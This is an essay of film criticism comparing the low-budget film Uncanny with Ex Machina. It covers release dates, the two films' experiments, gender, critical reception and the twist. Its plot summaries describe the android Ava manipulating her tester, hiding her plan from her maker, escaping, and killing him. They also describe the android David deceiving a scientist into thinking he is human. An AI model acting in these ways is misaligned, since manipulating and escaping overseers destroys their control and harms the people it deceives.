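Reviewers most often compare *Uncanny* with Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*. In Garland's film, Caleb, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a staff contest to spend a week at the remote home of Nathan, who runs the company. Nathan asks him to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, is conscious. During power cuts that she causes, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan, and Caleb, who is falling for her, agrees to help her escape. Nathan then reveals that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile and that the real test was whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into helping her. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors, and Ava gets out. She kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, his silent android companion, then covers herself in artificial skin and leaves Caleb locked inside.

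### Which film came first

Leutwyler shot his film first, but Garland showed his first.

| Date | *Uncanny* | *Ex Machina* |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 (Leutwyler's estimate) | Twelve-day shoot | |
| 15 July 2013 | | Filming begins |
| 16 December 2014 | | First public showing, in London |
| 21 January 2015 | | Opens in British cinemas |
| 31 January 2015 | Premiere in Santa Barbara | |
| 14 March 2015 | | South by Southwest festival, Texas |
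| 10 April 2015 | | Opens in American cinemas |
| 3 November 2015 | American DVD and video on demand | |

*Movie Uncanny Reviewed and Explained* says that *Uncanny* technically came out before Garland's *Ex Machina*, but this is true only of festival screenings in the United States. The mistake is understandable, because three days before *Uncanny* premiered in Santa Barbara, The Playlist's *A.I. Comes To Life In Clip From Sci-Fi ‘Uncanny’* said Garland would unveil *Ex Machina* "later this year", although it had opened in Britain a week earlier. Hill wrote that Leutwyler made his film three years before Garland's, but the shoots were about eleven months apart.

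Leutwyler told CrypticRock that some people thought the idea was stolen. The dates make copying in either direction unlikely. Chandrasoma pitched his story in about April 2012, more than a year before Garland started filming. Garland had his idea while preparing *Dredd* (2012), after reading a book by Murray Shanahan about consciousness and embodiment. Both directors also kept their films small to stay in control of them, which may explain why both films put a handful of people in one building. Garland's budget was still $15 million, at least 75 times that of *Uncanny*.

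When Leutwyler heard during post-production that *Ex Machina* was going ahead, he was a little concerned but thought his head start would be enough. He and Chandrasoma later saw the film together. Leutwyler told The Austin Chronicle that he had a sinking feeling and that Chandrasoma kicked him all the way through it, swearing. Leutwyler accepted that the set-up was the same but said the two films took it in very different directions. He also said he loved Garland's film.

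### Two different tests

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb knows from the start that Ava is a machine because he can see through parts of her body, but he is wrong about why he is there. Philip Kemp noted in *Film of the week*, his review for the British magazine *Sight and Sound*, that Nathan had even checked Caleb's taste in pornography to make sure Ava would be his type. In *Uncanny*, Joy is wrong about both why she is there and which resident is the machine.

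Ex Machina also has a hidden android, Kyoko. Nathan claims that she doesn't understand English, which accounts for her silence, much as ten years of isolation account for David's manners in Uncanny. When Kyoko peels back her skin in front of Caleb, he is so shaken that he cuts his own arm to check that he is human. Joy, by contrast, doesn't suspect David even after sleeping with him.

The two experiments need opposite conditions. Nathan lets Caleb know that Ava is a machine because he wants to see whether she can win him over anyway, while Castle has to conceal that David is a machine because he wants to see whether an expert will notice. Ava would fail Castle's test immediately because she looks like a machine. David might do well at Nathan's, since he wins Joy over, but the film never shows him using her affection to get something his makers don't want him to have.

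Nathan also draws the bolder conclusion that Ava's success in manipulating Caleb shows she is conscious. To escape, she has to work out what Caleb wants and follow a plan for days while hiding it from Nathan. This is good evidence of intelligence but, like David's charm, it doesn't show whether she feels anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, reviewing *Ex Machina* for New Scientist, suggested that its theme was whether Ava makes a conscious person feel that she is conscious, which is strictly a test of her effect on Caleb. Castle, as far as reviewers describe him, makes no claim about consciousness.

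Ava wants to leave and see the outside world. Kemp thought she had her own agenda as much as Nathan did, and Nathan says that consciousness needs intention. It is much harder to say what David wants. The strongest desire in *Uncanny* is Adam's for Joy, and Adam is human. Starburst preferred Ava to Adam for her growing self-awareness, but David would probably have compared no better.

Ava's goal also makes *Ex Machina* a story about losing control of a machine. Leutwyler expressed similar worries to CrypticRock, saying that an AI might come to see people as a cancer or a virus and try to eradicate them, and that he thought the technology needed some regulation. Nothing like that happens in *Uncanny*, where David does more or less what the experiment requires and Joy suffers because the men in charge of him wanted the experiment.

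Nathan's test in *Ex Machina* puts him in danger because the android passes it by trying to escape from him, and he dies in the film. In *Uncanny*, Castle gets what he wanted at little risk to himself, while Joy and David are harmed.

*Ex Machina* ends with Ava in a city crowd, where nobody can tell what she is. Kemp wrote that the scene makes us wonder how many others might soon be walking among us. *Uncanny* begins at roughly that point, with an android nobody has spotted. This approach was also cheaper, because the android just looks like Mark Webber for most of the film, whereas Garland's film, which won the Academy Award for visual effects, needed about 350 effects shots of robots. *Uncanny* depends much more on its reveal, because its audience doesn't know what David is, while Garland's audience knows what Ava is and waits to see what she will do.

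### Does swapping the genders help?

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan builds female androids, keeps them captive and sleeps with at least one of them. John Smistad's review for The Movie Blog, *“Uncanny”-The “Un-Ex Machina”*, has an introduction complaining that Garland's film "descended into a 'men and their sex toys' picture". In the journal Science Fiction Film and Television, Nick Jones accepted that *Ex Machina* equates women with machines but argued that it does so to criticise the idea and the masculine culture behind it.

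In *Uncanny* the visitor is a woman, and the inventor and the android are both male. Shaw, writing for the site Eye for Film, thought this change from *Ex Machina* was deliberate and important. It replaces the posturing between two men with a woman's renewed passion for science and her slowly growing affection for a troubled genius. Shaw concluded that *Uncanny* "sheds a lot of the problems around gender" in Garland's film.

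Den of Geek's reviewer didn't think *Uncanny* was meant to comment on gender politics and laughed at one gratuitous shot of Joy's cleavage. The reviewer still found the film's depiction of exploitation generally less exploitative than that of *Ex Machina*, partly because the inventor in *Uncanny* doesn't build robots with sexual attraction in mind.

That reason no longer holds after the reveal. Adam built an android that could sleep with a woman without her noticing it was an android, and Castle used it to do that. Bitel saw the worst masculine imperatives at work in the film and compared the plot to a chess game in which it is unclear until the end whether the aim is to capture the queen or sacrifice her. If Joy is the queen, the men both capture and sacrifice her.

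One Rotten Tomatoes user sympathised with Adam as a lonely man pushed aside by a rival, thought many men would relate to him, and called it "almost a shame" that he was an AI. The reveal that Adam is human removes that objection, but it also makes him harder to forgive for spying on Joy and trying to force a kiss on her, because he should have known better, while a malfunctioning android might not have.

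The swap looks less like an improvement when we compare what the two women do. Ava outwits two men and walks away, while Joy, an expert in the right field, gets almost everything wrong because the men around her have arranged it. Leutwyler could borrow Jones's defence and say that he shows this treatment in order to condemn it. But Garland gives Ava a plan and an escape, while Leutwyler disposes of Joy's career in a few lines. Shaw's view fits the film only up to the reveal, whereas Bitel's fits all of it. Starburst criticised even the earlier part, calling the lone woman's unexplained attraction to an arrogant recluse a disappointing throwback in a genre that critics already fault for its female characters.

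### Festivals, scores and an unconfirmed prize

Leutwyler, a graduate of the University of California, Santa Barbara, attended the festival there. According to KEYT's *“Uncanny” Filmmakers Share Their Film*, the programme had three screenings, one at 8:30 on a Sunday morning. The Chlotrudis reviewer saw the film at the Boston science fiction festival on 7 February 2015, a week after the premiere. It then played at Sci-Fi-London (29 May to 5 June) and at the Edinburgh International Film Festival later in June. *Movie Uncanny Reviewed and Explained* calls Edinburgh the international premiere, but the London screening was earlier. The Texas premiere followed on 14 October.

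The same post says that *Uncanny* won the Best Film Award in Boston, without giving a source. Leutwyler's speaker biography, Advertising Week's *Matthew Leutwyler*, calls the film "multi-award winning" but doesn't name an award. The festival's own list of winners, Boston SciFi's *SF45 FESTIVAL AWARDS*, goes back only to the 43rd festival, and *Uncanny* played at the 40th, so the film's absence from the list doesn't rule out the prize, which remains unconfirmed.

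Few professional critics reviewed *Uncanny*. In January 2026 its Rotten Tomatoes page listed only one critic's review, Bitel's. It omitted Justin Lowe's review for The Hollywood Reporter, in which he found the script too simplistic to be fully involving. By comparison, Rotten Tomatoes has collected 289 reviews of *Ex Machina*, 92% of them positive. Most of what we know about the reception of *Uncanny* comes from genre sites, bloggers and disc reviewers.

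Audiences were lukewarm on average. The same Rotten Tomatoes page gave an audience score of 46% from more than 250 ratings. In June 2026, The Movie Browser, a site that collects ratings, listed the film at 6.2 out of 10 on IMDb and 5.9 on TMDB, two film databases.

Leutwyler told CrypticRock that people rate the film either a 10 or a 1. IMDb's average of 6.2 can't confirm this, because either a mix of tens and ones or a lot of sixes could produce a similar figure. Most reviewers who scored the film gave it something in between. Den of Geek gave it 4 out of 5, Shaw three and a half stars, Kneel Before Blog 7.5 out of 10, and the blog post *Uncanny Resemblance* (2016) a B-. Hill gave it 10 out of 10.

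### What reviewers disagreed about

The most enthusiastic reviewers admired how much thought had gone into such a cheap film. Bitel counted it among his three favourites at Sci-Fi-London and praised its writing and its "perfect nuance". Copernicus, reviewing for Ain't It Cool News, called it "a rare breed of thoughtful, independent science fiction" and was surprised that such a good-looking film had cost so little. CHUD's reviewer liked its treatment of how easily technology can deceive people who don't understand it.

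Starburst thought the film was less clever than it was meant to be. Sauvé found it intriguing for about thirty minutes, which he said was fifteen more than many science fiction films manage. He respected its ambition but not the result. Leo, who runs Qwipster, compared it to a long episode of *The Twilight Zone* and thought that, apart from its ideas, it was no better than a direct-to-video film. He and Starburst both complained about the constant lens flares.

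How viewers respond to the film depends partly on whether they enjoy long technical conversations. Leutwyler admitted that it was slow and talky and that people with no interest in science might hear only "techno gobbledygook". Even if the science is as accurate as he insisted, accuracy doesn't make a conversation dramatic, and Sauvé thought the jargon added little.

The romance is a more serious problem. The Chlotrudis reviewer couldn't see what attracted Joy to David, who lacked charisma and wasn't endearingly awkward enough to make up for it. Joy also didn't have seven days' worth of work to do, and the captions counting the days made this more obvious. Den of Geek disagreed about the romance, crediting Griffiths and Webber with great chemistry and a believable relationship.

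David's lack of charm is a flaw even if it can be read as a clue that he is a machine. The experiment works only if he can win Joy over, so a viewer who doesn't believe in the romance has no reason to believe in Castle's success either. The uncomfortable ending also lost some of its effect on the Chlotrudis reviewer, because the film hadn't convinced him of the attraction.

Leo's complaint that Joy lacks curiosity is also about the romance, which distracts her. Kneel Before Blog liked Griffiths but thought many of her lines would have sounded more natural coming from David or Adam.

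Reviewers came closest to agreeing about Rogers, who plays a man imitating a machine. Kneel Before Blog said that he had the movements and mannerisms of a machine "nailed down to a tee", and Leo found him very convincing as something between human and not quite human. The Rotten Tomatoes user who felt for Adam criticised Webber's acting because he seemed just as much like an AI as Adam did, but Webber's character is in fact an AI.

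### Is the twist too easy to guess?

Many reviewers saw the reveal coming. Kneel Before Blog's reviewer worked it out fairly early and thought it a little too obvious, Sauvé saw it long before it happened, and Leo noticed "a lot of tells". The early trick with Adam evidently didn't stop them from looking for another. Some viewers were surprised, though. UpcomingDiscs, a disc review site, began with a firm idea of where the story was going and was completely wrong, and Smistad didn't see either of the last two twists coming.

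These guesses don't show that Joy should have known. Reviewers know they are watching a science fiction thriller and that thrillers often have twists, while Joy thinks she is on a work assignment.

Hill guessed the twist and still gave the film full marks. *Uncanny Resemblance* complained that the ending was telegraphed yet still felt unearned, and that it undermined the character scenes before it. Moria liked the opening but said the later twist ruined the film. It objected to the logic of the swap, which clearer clues wouldn't have fixed. Sauvé thought the coda made matters worse by filling the plot with contradictions.

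### In the shadow of Ex Machina

Den of Geek said *Uncanny* was definitely better than *Ex Machina*, though it also called it unfair to argue about which was better. Smistad found *Ex Machina* underwhelming, and Holmes preferred the more open ending of *Uncanny*. *Uncanny Resemblance* called Leutwyler's film the lesser work on every level, but its author wondered what he would have thought if he had seen it before *Ex Machina*.

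Some reviewers wrote about *Uncanny* before *Ex Machina* opened in America. Copernicus covered the premiere, Leo published his review on 4 February 2015, and the Chlotrudis reviewer saw the film three days later. None mentioned Garland's film. Copernicus was delighted, while the other two found *Uncanny* interesting but flawed. Later reviewers had much the same range of opinion, so although *Ex Machina* probably drew attention away from *Uncanny*, it doesn't explain the mixed reviews. The Chlotrudis reviewer already thought stories about artificial intelligence were becoming so common that this one needed to be a little better to stand out.
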